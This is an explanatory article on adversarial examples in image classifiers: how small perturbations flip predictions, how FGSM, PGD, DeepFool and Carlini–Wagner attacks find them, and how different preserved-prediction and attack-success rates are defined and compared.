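# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: flipped predictions, preserved predictions and what the rate of preservation measures

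## What is an adversarial example, and how can a tiny change flip a classifier's answer?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier changes its answer but a person would not. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that names the category of a picture, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Networks learn to do this from large sets of labelled photographs and are often very accurate on new photographs of the same sort, but they can fail on an altered copy that looks identical to the original.

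Researchers who study adversarial examples often count the predictions that stay the same after a change. Some count the correct answers that an attacker fails to change, and a high count is good for anyone who relies on the classifier. Others start with images that already fool the classifier and count how many are still misclassified after JPEG compression, after being photographed, or by a different classifier. In that case, a high count is bad for the classifier's users. Interpreting either count requires knowing what a classifier computes and what the attacker may change.

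### Images, scores and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Photographs from ImageNet, a much bigger collection usually used with 1,000 classes, have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers at the size many networks take in. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, so altering the image moves the point.

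A classifier turns an image x into one score per class. Its prediction, f(x), is the class with the highest score. Most networks also rescale the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and papers report the predicted class's number as the network's "confidence".

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so its answer changes from "cat" to "dog" where the two scores tie. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of images where their scores tie. An image's prediction cannot change until the image reaches a boundary, so the distance to the nearest boundary is the size of the smallest change that can flip the prediction. Test accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each image is on, not on how far away the boundary is, so a classifier can score very well even when nearly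 all the test images are right next to a boundary.

### The budget, and what 8/255 means

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is another list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image. With no limit on δ the exercise is trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a budget ε, the largest size of δ that they allow, along with a norm, which is the rule for measuring that size. The lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, give the two common choices:

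- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. A budget in this norm caps every value separately, and the attacker may move all of them at once.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the root. A budget in this norm caps the total, and the attacker may spread it thinly or spend it in one place.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every red, green and blue value in the image go up or down by at most 8 steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), this budget is the most common setting for CIFAR images.

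A budget means little without its norm, because the two norms allow quite different changes to an image. If all 3,072 values move by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also allow the attacker to change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which the L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out.

### "Changed" and "wrong" are different tests

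Papers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each one compares with the new prediction, f(x + δ). Write c(x) for the true class of an image:

- f(x + δ) ≠ f(x): the prediction has changed.
- f(x + δ) ≠ c(x): the new prediction differs from the true class of the original image.
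- f(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ): the new prediction differs from the true class of the altered image.

A classifier may label a photograph of a dog "cat" before anyone has altered it. If a perturbation then changes the prediction to "dog", which is correct, an author who counts changed predictions records a success for the attacker, but one who counts wrong predictions does not. If the prediction stays "cat", only the second author records a success, because the prediction is still wrong but has not changed.

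Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions coincide when the classifier is right about the original image and the perturbation does not change the true class, a condition they call "truth proximity". They favour comparing the prediction with the altered image's true class, because only that comparison guarantees that a mismatch is an error. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually have no labels for altered images. They therefore carry over the original label and assume the perturbation budget is small enough for that label to stay correct.

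Under that assumption, an adversarial example is an image x + δ within the budget that the classifier gets wrong even though the image's true class has not changed. (Small changes do sometimes alter what a picture shows, and then a preserved prediction can be the mistake.) The wrong class that the classifier outputs is called the adversarial label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to produce any wrong class, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a specific one.

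### Ostriches, a panda and a gibbon

People were fooling learned classifiers well before deep networks came to dominate computer vision. Spammers got past early filters by padding their messages with innocent words. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists a study of attacks on a spam filter among the field's forerunners.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that they could make accurate networks misclassify photographs through changes too small for people to see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". In their best-known set of pictures, the network labels altered photographs of quite different things as "ostrich".

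In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published a picture that introductions to the subject still reprint. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a pattern in which every value was plus or minus 0.007, which on that network's input scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The result looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

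In that example, the wrong answer had far higher confidence than the right one, so discarding low-confidence predictions would have removed "panda" and kept "gibbon". When the network received the pattern by itself, which looks like coloured static, it predicted "nematode" at 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint image of a gibbon.

Such changes still fool ordinary classifiers in 2026. One CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0%. Networks specially trained to resist these changes succeed only in part. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the accuracy of one such ImageNet network fell from 75.0% on clean images to 53.6% under a standard set of attacks at 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that such networks still lose a substantial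 amount of accuracy on clean images.

### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, and their argument uses only addition. Researchers had first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too nonlinear.

Consider the simplest possible classifier, with two classes and a single score. It multiplies each of the n values in the image by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

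score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". After the attacker adds δ, the score is w·x + w·δ, so the only thing that matters about the perturbation is the sum w·δ. Under an L∞ budget the attacker's best move is to change every value by the full ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

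ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is m, this comes to ε × m × n. The largest change to any one value is still ε however many values there are, while the shift grows with n.

Suppose a CIFAR-sized image, which has 3,072 values, scores 1.5, comfortably "cat", and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. If each value can change by at most 8/255, changing one value moves the score by at most 0.031 × 0.02, or about 0.0006, which is roughly 1/2,400 of the score. Changing all 3,072 in the right directions lowers the score by 1.93, from 1.5 to −0.43, and the prediction becomes "dog". A change of just over 6/255 per value would be enough to bring the score to zero.

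These weights are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but real linear classifiers behave in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of clean images. Under a perturbation of this form with ε = 0.25 it made errors on 99%. (A quarter of the full brightness range is plainly visible, though people can still read the digits.)

Deep networks are not linear classifiers, but their most common building block, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. A network of ReLUs is therefore linear in pieces, as Mądry and colleagues note, and near a given image it may act much like a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea by treating networks as linear around each image and taking a single step of size ε. If the scores bent sharply over that distance, the step should often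 have failed to cause an error. But with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network (the standard design for images) misclassified 87.15% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

There is now a proof along these lines for networks that nobody has trained. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider two-class convolutional networks with random weights, and their reasoning is easy to follow in outline. With high probability, three things hold:

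1. The score at the starting image is no larger than some constant a.
2. The slope of the score at that image is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the slope changes by no more than C/3.

The slope is then at least 2C/3 everywhere in that neighbourhood. Moving 2a/C downhill lowers the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. The required L2 distance is of the order of the image's length divided by √n. For 3,072 values, that is about 2% of the length, times a constant that depends on the network's design. The theorem covers smooth activations and a fixed number of layers, but it does not cover the effect of training.

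In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) call the formal argument for the linear explanation "unconvincing". They describe classes of images on which linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they observe that the alterations to the 3s and 7s look nothing like the alteration to the panda. They propose that the images of a class lie on a thin sheet within the space of possible images, and that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary runs close alongside that sheet.

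The objection is a strong one because the score is also a sum over n values and can grow as images get larger. Having more pixels therefore does not automatically make a classifier easier to attack. A perturbation can flip the answer only if ε times the sum of the absolute weights is larger than the original score. If the cat in the worked example had scored 2.5 instead of 1.5, no perturbation within 8/255 could have flipped the answer. Invisible changes can add up to a flipped answer, but whether they do for a given classifier depends on where its training put the boundary.

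### Why random noise rarely does the same

Cameras add grain to every photograph, but it usually doesn't change a classifier's answer. Szegedy and colleagues added much heavier random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, yet 51% of the predictions were still correct. When they tested adversarial versions of the digits, which looked almost untouched, 0% of the predictions were correct.

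The worked example shows why. Suppose all 3,072 values again move by the full 8/255, but a coin toss decides each direction. Each change still shifts the score by 0.0006, but about half push it up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical total is 0.0006 × √3,072, or about 0.035, compared with 1.93 when the attacker chose the directions. Changing the classifier's answer from "cat" takes a shift of 1.5, about 43 times the typical random one, and no realistic number of random attempts would produce a shift that large.

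Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary. A random perturbation therefore has to be about √n times as long as the shortest one that works to flip the prediction. That is a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for ImageNet images. The result holds up to constants for linear classifiers, and it extends to curved boundaries if they do not curve too much.

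How often would a random draw succeed by luck? Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, worked out a limit for a flat boundary at L2 distance ε from the image. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, the chance that one draw lands on the far side is at most

½ × (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

They also ran the experiment on networks that each separate two CIFAR-10 classes. About 90% of the test images were vulnerable to an adversarial attack. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball several times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found, and checked whether any of them flipped the prediction. The middle column below shows their formula applied to 3,072 values.

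| Radius of the noise, as a multiple of the adversarial perturbation | Highest chance of a flip per draw, flat boundary | Attackable test images that any of 2,000 draws flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

The measured shares are small in the upper rows, but far higher than the formula predicts. At ten times the size, the formula gives each draw a one in ten million chance of flipping the prediction, so 2,000 draws should flip about one image in 5,000. They flipped two in five. Real boundaries curve, which the formula ignores. The attack also probably did not always find the shortest way across the boundary, in which case the noise was larger, relative to the true distance, than the multiples suggest. The contrast is sharper on ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many values. On one standard network, 94.2% of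 the images were open to attack, and noise at ten times the size flipped only 2.5% of those.

A classifier whose predictions stay the same under heavy noise may therefore still have a boundary very close to nearly every image. Training with noise also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

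## How are the perturbations found?

With a linear classifier, an attacker can find the best perturbation directly from the weights. A deep network has no single list of weights to use this way, but it has a gradient at every image. The gradient lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which some output of the network rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure engineers use to train networks, also computes this gradient.

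The output that matters here is the loss L(x, y), which is low when the network has high confidence in class y and high when it doesn't. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use the most common loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in y. It is 0.11 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 1%. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

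maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the true class and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. The loss of a deep network has many peaks, and no formula gives the highest one within the budget, so practical attacks climb by following the gradient.

An attacker can also look for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, with no budget fixed in advance. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compares this problem with the fixed-budget one. With a fixed budget, researchers report the share of images on which the attack succeeds. A minimum-distance attack nearly always succeeds, so they report the average length of the perturbation instead.

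### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The single step that Goodfellow and colleagues used to test their linear explanation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" turns each of its entries into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The cat-and-dog attack in the previous section used the same rule.

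In a deep network, the gradient at the original image may poorly predict how the loss changes once the image has moved by ε. Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on Inception v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The smallest budgets, starting at 2/255, cut its accuracy by half. Raising the budget to 32/255 barely lowered accuracy further.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

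xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π stands for projection, which means replacing a point by the nearest point of a permitted set. (Despite the name, the attacker is going up the loss, not down.) PGD needs two projections:

- The first returns the image to the budget ball, the set of all images within ε of the original. In the L∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of where it started. In the L2 norm, it means shrinking the whole perturbation: if δ is too long, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖.
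- The second returns every value to the valid range, 0 to 255 (or 0 to 1 after rescaling). A value of 257 becomes 255, and a value of −3 becomes 0.

The second projection, which clips values to the valid range, can't undo the first. The original image is valid, so clipping only moves a value back towards its original.

Two steps on an image of two grey pixels show both projections at work. Let the pixels be 120 and 252, the L∞ budget 8 and the step size 5, all on the 0–255 scale. Write a and b for the changes to the two pixels, and suppose the classifier computes

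score = 10 − 2a − b + ab/2,

where a positive score again means "cat". The original image scores 10. The loss for "cat" rises as the score falls, so each step moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the score. The slope of the score is −2 + b/2 for the first pixel and −1 + a/2 for the second.

At the start, a and b are zero and the slopes are −2 and −1, so the attacker raises both pixels. After that step, a is 5, b is 3, and the slopes are now −0.5 and +1.5, so the attacker should keep raising the first pixel but lower the second.

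| Step | Start | After moving by 5 | After projection to the budget ball | After projection to valid values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (120, 252) | (125, 257) | (125, 257) | (125, 255) | 4.5, "cat" |
| 2 | (125, 255) | (130, 250) | (128, 250) | (128, 250) | −12, "dog" |

FGSM with the same budget would raise both pixels by 8, to (128, 260), which clips to (128, 255). That image scores 3 and is still classified as "cat". Raising the second pixel lowered the score at the original image, but it was the wrong direction once the first pixel had changed. Two more PGD steps would reach (128, 244), where the score is −30, the lowest within the budget.

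The difference is just as clear on real networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with a budget of 16/255. A single step of 16/255 fooled it on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of 1.6/255, with the gradient recomputed at each step, fooled it on 99.6%.

Gradient ascent can still stop at a poor local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues run PGD from multiple random points within the budget. For each of five images, they ran it from 100,000 random starts. The end points were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that a few isolated higher maxima might exist. A failed PGD attack is therefore evidence, but not proof, that an image has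 no adversarial example within the budget.

PGD remains the usual starting point. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack, and AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for many published robustness figures, includes versions of it. The settings vary between papers. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts. Kurakin and colleagues started at the original image and changed each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each step, a version they named the basic iterative method.

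### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

The attacks so far are untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss of the chosen wrong class k instead of raising the loss of the true class, which changes one sign and one label in the formula:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, k)) )

Kurakin and colleagues used a targeted attack because ImageNet has many similar classes, and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. For each image, they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produced mistakes such as a dog classified as an aeroplane.

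An attack's success rate depends on the attacker's goal, and a one-step attack has a much harder time when it must produce a specific wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared attacks on 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each. FGSM succeeded on every image when any wrong class counted, but on only 2% when the target was chosen at random and on none when the target was the least likely class. The iterative version succeeded on 99% and 98% with the same targets.

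### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, so the attacker must have the network's weights or some other way to run backpropagation through it. Researchers call this white-box access. Carlini and Wagner defend it as a conservative assumption, since an attacker without the weights can often train a substitute network and attack that.

An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, or nothing at all. Wang and colleagues divide these attacks by what the attacker has to work with:

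- **The scores.** The attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging a pixel value, querying the classifier and noting how the scores move. Doing this one value at a time on a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods economise.
- **The predicted class only.** The attacker can start from an image that the classifier already puts in the wrong class and move it towards the original in small steps, checking each time that the answer is still wrong.
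- **No queries.** The attacker makes adversarial examples on one classifier, the source model, and tries them on another, the receiving model.

How much access the attacker has to a network greatly changes its measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks was 46% accurate under their white-box attack, but more than 64% accurate under weaker black-box attacks.

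### Stopping just past the boundary

PGD with a fixed budget keeps raising the loss after the prediction flips, since any perturbation within the budget is allowed, and the image often ends up well inside the wrong class. Minimum-distance attacks are designed to avoid this by searching for the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the linear case. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b, where b is a constant, the nearest point on the boundary lies straight along the weights, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is

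r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

This is a projection too, with the decision boundary as the permitted set. For a deep network, DeepFool approximates each class's score by a linear function around the current image, finds the nearest resulting boundary and moves the image there. It repeats this until the prediction changes. The result is not guaranteed to be the shortest perturbation, but it is far shorter than FGSM's. On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image. For FGSM, the figure was 4.7%, about 25 times as much, with ε set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

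The formula for r gives a perturbation that moves the image exactly onto the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to push the image across. This extra 2% is the overshoot, the distance the attack pushes an image past the boundary as a fraction of the distance needed to reach it.

Carlini and Wagner let the attacker choose the overshoot indirectly. Write Zᵢ for the network's score for class i before it rescales the scores into confidences. Their L2 attack looks for the δ that minimises

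‖δ‖² + c · max( (highest Zᵢ among the other classes) − Zₖ, −κ ),

where k is the target class and all the scores are those of the altered image. The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second rewards a higher score for the target, but only until the target leads every other class by κ, the confidence parameter. Beyond that lead, a further push earns nothing and still adds length. Zhang and colleagues describe the consequence: the distance term pulls the image back towards the original, and it oscillates around the required lead. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 for their main attacks, so the search settles right at the boundary.

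The constant c balances the two terms. The attack is slow because it runs a binary search for the smallest c that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values valid without clipping by writing each value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over v. On Inception v3, their average untargeted perturbation had an L2 length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. When the target was the least likely class, their average length was 2.22.

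Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead of the confidences to get around defensive distillation, a new defence at the time that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the raw scores so large that the network's confidence rounded to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. This left gradient attacks with nothing to follow, although the adversarial examples still existed. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which used the raw scores, succeeded on every image.

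The same defence shows why κ is hard to compare between networks. The average total size of the scores was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one, so a lead of 10 would be large on the first and small on the second. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, relates κ to the classifier's confidence in the target class. Because κ is a lead in score, not a distance, the overshoot it produces depends on how steeply the scores change near the boundary.

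### What rounding to whole pixel values can undo

Attack software usually treats pixel values as real numbers, but JPEG, PNG and BMP files hold only whole numbers, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *DMS* (2024). Saving an adversarial example in one of these formats therefore changes it slightly, by up to 0.5 per pixel value if the software rounds to the nearest whole number.

The linear classifier from the previous section, which gave the cat a score of 1.5, shows how such a small change can matter. Every value has to move by 6.23 steps of 1/255 to reach the boundary. The table lists the end point of each attack before and after rounding.

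| Attack | Change per value, in steps of 1/255 | Score | Overshoot | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | just over 6.23 | just below 0 | almost 0% | +0.05, "cat" |
| DeepFool, η = 0.02 | 6.35 | −0.03 | 2% | +0.05, "cat" |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 8 | −0.43 | 29% | −0.43, "dog" |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0.5 | 8.30 | −0.50 | 33% | −0.43, "dog" |

The first two perturbations both round to 6 steps, which is not quite enough. This example is harsher than most because every value rounds against the attacker. In a real perturbation the fractions differ, and the rounding errors partly cancel. But real minimum-distance perturbations can be much smaller than 6 steps. An L2 length of 0.32, spread evenly over the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input, is about 0.16 of a step per value, so rounding to the nearest whole step would erase it.

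*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 published attack tools and counted their successes before and after rounding. Fourteen had fewer successes after rounding. On sets of 100 ImageNet images, DeepFool's success rate fell from 100% to 23%, and that of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack with default settings fell from 100% to 10%. An attack that uses only the predicted class and moves along the decision boundary fell from 100% to 28%. The basic iterative method, which moves in whole-number steps, stayed at 100%. The tools attacked different networks, and only some aimed for a particular wrong class, so these figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

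Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade" their examples. For their own results, they corrected this by searching the nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time, and the search never failed. Bu and colleagues found that this method sharply reduced the number of adversarial examples lost to rounding on handwritten digits, without making the perturbations larger. Raising κ also helped, but it made the perturbations larger. Zhu and colleagues instead use the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

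Another test by Bu and colleagues comes closest to isolating the cause. They ran the basic iterative method from a different library, Foolbox, which by default adds a binary search between the adversarial example and the original image to find the boundary. Turning on this search raised the share of successes lost to rounding from 0% to 90%. The search removes nearly all the overshoot but also leaves fractional pixel values for rounding to change, so the test can't completely separate the two effects. Still, rounding changes each value by at most half a step, which could hardly have undone so many examples unless they were very close to the boundary. Compression and photography alter an image far more than rounding does. If few minimum-distance examples survive them, it may be because the attacker stopped at the boundary, and the same processes might undo few examples from an attacker who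 went further.

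## What exactly does a preserved-prediction rate count?

The share of adversarial examples that survive rounding is one preserved-prediction rate, but the term does not name a single standard statistic. Papers report accuracy under attack, success rates, transfer rates, matching rates and destruction rates, and two papers may use the same name for different calculations.

The general form is simple. Take a set S of images, apply a change T to each one, run a classifier g on the results, and count how often its prediction equals a reference label r(x):

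preserved-prediction rate = (number of images x in S for which g(T(x)) = r(x)) ÷ (number of images in S)

A reader needs to know four things to interpret the result:

- The population S may be a whole test set, only the images that the classifier gets right, or only the images on which an attack has succeeded.
- The change T may be a perturbation alone, or a perturbation followed by something else, such as compression.
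- The classifier g may be the one that the attacker targeted or a different one.
- The reference label r(x) may be the image's true class, the classifier's prediction on the clean image, or the adversarial label.

Many papers instead report the fraction of mismatches, which is one minus this rate. An attack success rate of 80% and a preserved-prediction rate of 20% can therefore describe the same result.

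### Three reference labels

When the reference label is the true class, the rate counts correct answers. One such rate is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both in their original form and under every perturbation within the budget. T is then the worst perturbation for each image. An attack can fail to find that perturbation, so accuracy measured under a particular attack may be higher than the true robust accuracy.

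When the reference label is the clean prediction f(x), the rate counts unchanged predictions, whether right or wrong. It therefore measures prediction stability and can be computed on unlabelled photographs. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) uses this reference label for both attacks and defences. An attack succeeds if it changes the prediction, and a defence aims to make the prediction on the altered image match the clean prediction. A defence can therefore succeed even if the clean prediction it restores is wrong.

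Every image that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards stability, so stability is never lower than robust accuracy. The difference is the share of images that the classifier gives the same wrong label whatever the attacker does. That share can be large. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has 100% stability but 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

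The choice between these two reference labels matters most when clean accuracy is low. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) attacked a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and classifies 54.25% of clean images correctly, so its clean prediction differs from the true class for nearly half the images. They tried to recover the original prediction from the adversarial label. Against an untargeted FGSM attack, their first guess matched the clean prediction in 16.30% of cases and the true class in 12.52%.

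The third possible reference is the adversarial label. The same-label survival rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that keep this label. The plain survival rate is less strict because it counts any wrong class. It equals one minus the destruction rate, which is Kurakin and colleagues' term for the share of successful adversarial examples that return to the true class.

Whether a high rate favours the attacker or the defender depends on the reference label. An attacker wants the prediction to differ from the true class or the clean prediction, but wants an adversarial label to persist. High stability, where the reference is the clean prediction, is a less reliable sign of a good defence than high robust accuracy, because it also counts wrong predictions that stay the same.

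### One experiment, many percentages

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and a classifier gets 900 of them right. An attacker perturbs those 900 and flips 800 of the predictions, but leaves the other 100 images alone because the classifier already gets them wrong. All 1,000 images then go through a further change, such as compression. The table shows what happens to each group.

| Images | Clean prediction | After the attack | After the further change |
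|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | wrong | same wrong class | same wrong class |
| 100 | correct | correct | correct |
| 480 | correct | adversarial label | same adversarial label |
| 120 | correct | adversarial label | another wrong class |
| 200 | correct | adversarial label | correct |

Before the further change, the classifier is right about 100 of the 1,000 images, so its measured robust accuracy is 10%. Its prediction matches the clean one on 200 images (the 100 on which the attack failed and the 100 that nobody attacked), so its measured stability is 20%. A stronger attack might lower both figures. Stability might also fall if the attacker tried to change the wrong predictions on the 100 unattacked images.

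After the further change, three more rates follow:

- Same-label survival is 480/800 = 60%.
- Survival is (480 + 120)/800 = 75%.
- The error rate over all images is (480 + 120 + 100)/1,000 = 70%.

Someone promoting the compression step as a defence could correctly report that it tripled accuracy under attack, from 10% to 30%, and an attacker could also correctly report that three quarters of the adversarial examples survived it.

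Two rates can also be equal but count different images. The classifier got 600 of the 1,000 images right at first, wrong under attack and still wrong afterwards, which is 60%. The same-label survival rate is also 60%, but it excludes the 120 of those images that changed to another wrong class, and it has a different denominator.

### Which images are in the denominator

Even "attack success rate" has at least three definitions, which give three different values for the first stage of this experiment. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* divides the number of changed predictions by the number of images, which gives 800/1,000 = 80%. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) counts a success only where the clean prediction was right, and divides by the number of such images, which gives 800/900 = 88.9%. Wang and colleagues use the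 misclassified share of all adversarial images. If that set includes all 1,000 images, the rate is 900/1,000 = 90%, because the 100 images that were misclassified from the start also count as successes.

Such initial errors may explain an odd pattern in Wang and colleagues' results. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, including an ordinary one, VGG-16, and one trained on adversarial examples. Against VGG-16, the success rate was 36.5% for the basic iterative method and 95.3% for the strongest attack in the same group. Against the adversarially trained network, the rates were 39.7% and 47.6%. If that network gets many clean images wrong, an attack that flipped no predictions might still score close to 40%.

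Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, show how much the denominator can matter. They made adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on another that had different random starting weights. They calculated one error rate over the source successes (images the first network got right when clean and wrong after the attack) and another over all the perturbed images.

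| Attack | Second network's error rate on source successes | Second network's error rate on all images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative attack aimed at the least likely class | 13% | 32% |

The last row changes most, and clean errors can account for nearly all of the difference. These networks classify about 78% of clean images correctly, and the least-likely-class attack fools the source model almost every time. Source successes therefore make up about 78% of the images, and 13% of those is about 10% of the total. The remaining 22 points match the share of clean images that these networks get wrong.

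FGSM's rate is lower when it is computed over all images instead of only those on which the attack fooled the source model. FGSM failed to fool the source model on 35% of the images, and these are probably harder to attack on the second network too. The choice of denominator also changes FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method, which is ten points on source successes but only one point on all images.

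The two columns describe different attackers, so neither is the correct one. As Kurakin and colleagues explain, the first column fits an attacker who tests every image on their own network and sends only those that work. The second fits an attacker who perturbs every available image and sends them all.

For comparing how well adversarial examples carry over, though, a rate restricted to successes is more informative. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability. With F for the source model, G for the receiving model and y for the true class, it is

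P( G(x + δ) ≠ y, given that F(x) = G(x) = y and F(x + δ) ≠ y ).

Some earlier work had used the joint probability, the chance that all of these things happen together. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny objects that a joint probability also depends on the accuracy of both models and on how often the attack fools the source model. In the worked example, if a weaker attack had flipped 400 predictions instead of 800 and three quarters of those flips had still survived, the joint rate would have dropped from 60% to 30%, while the survival rate would have stayed at 75%.

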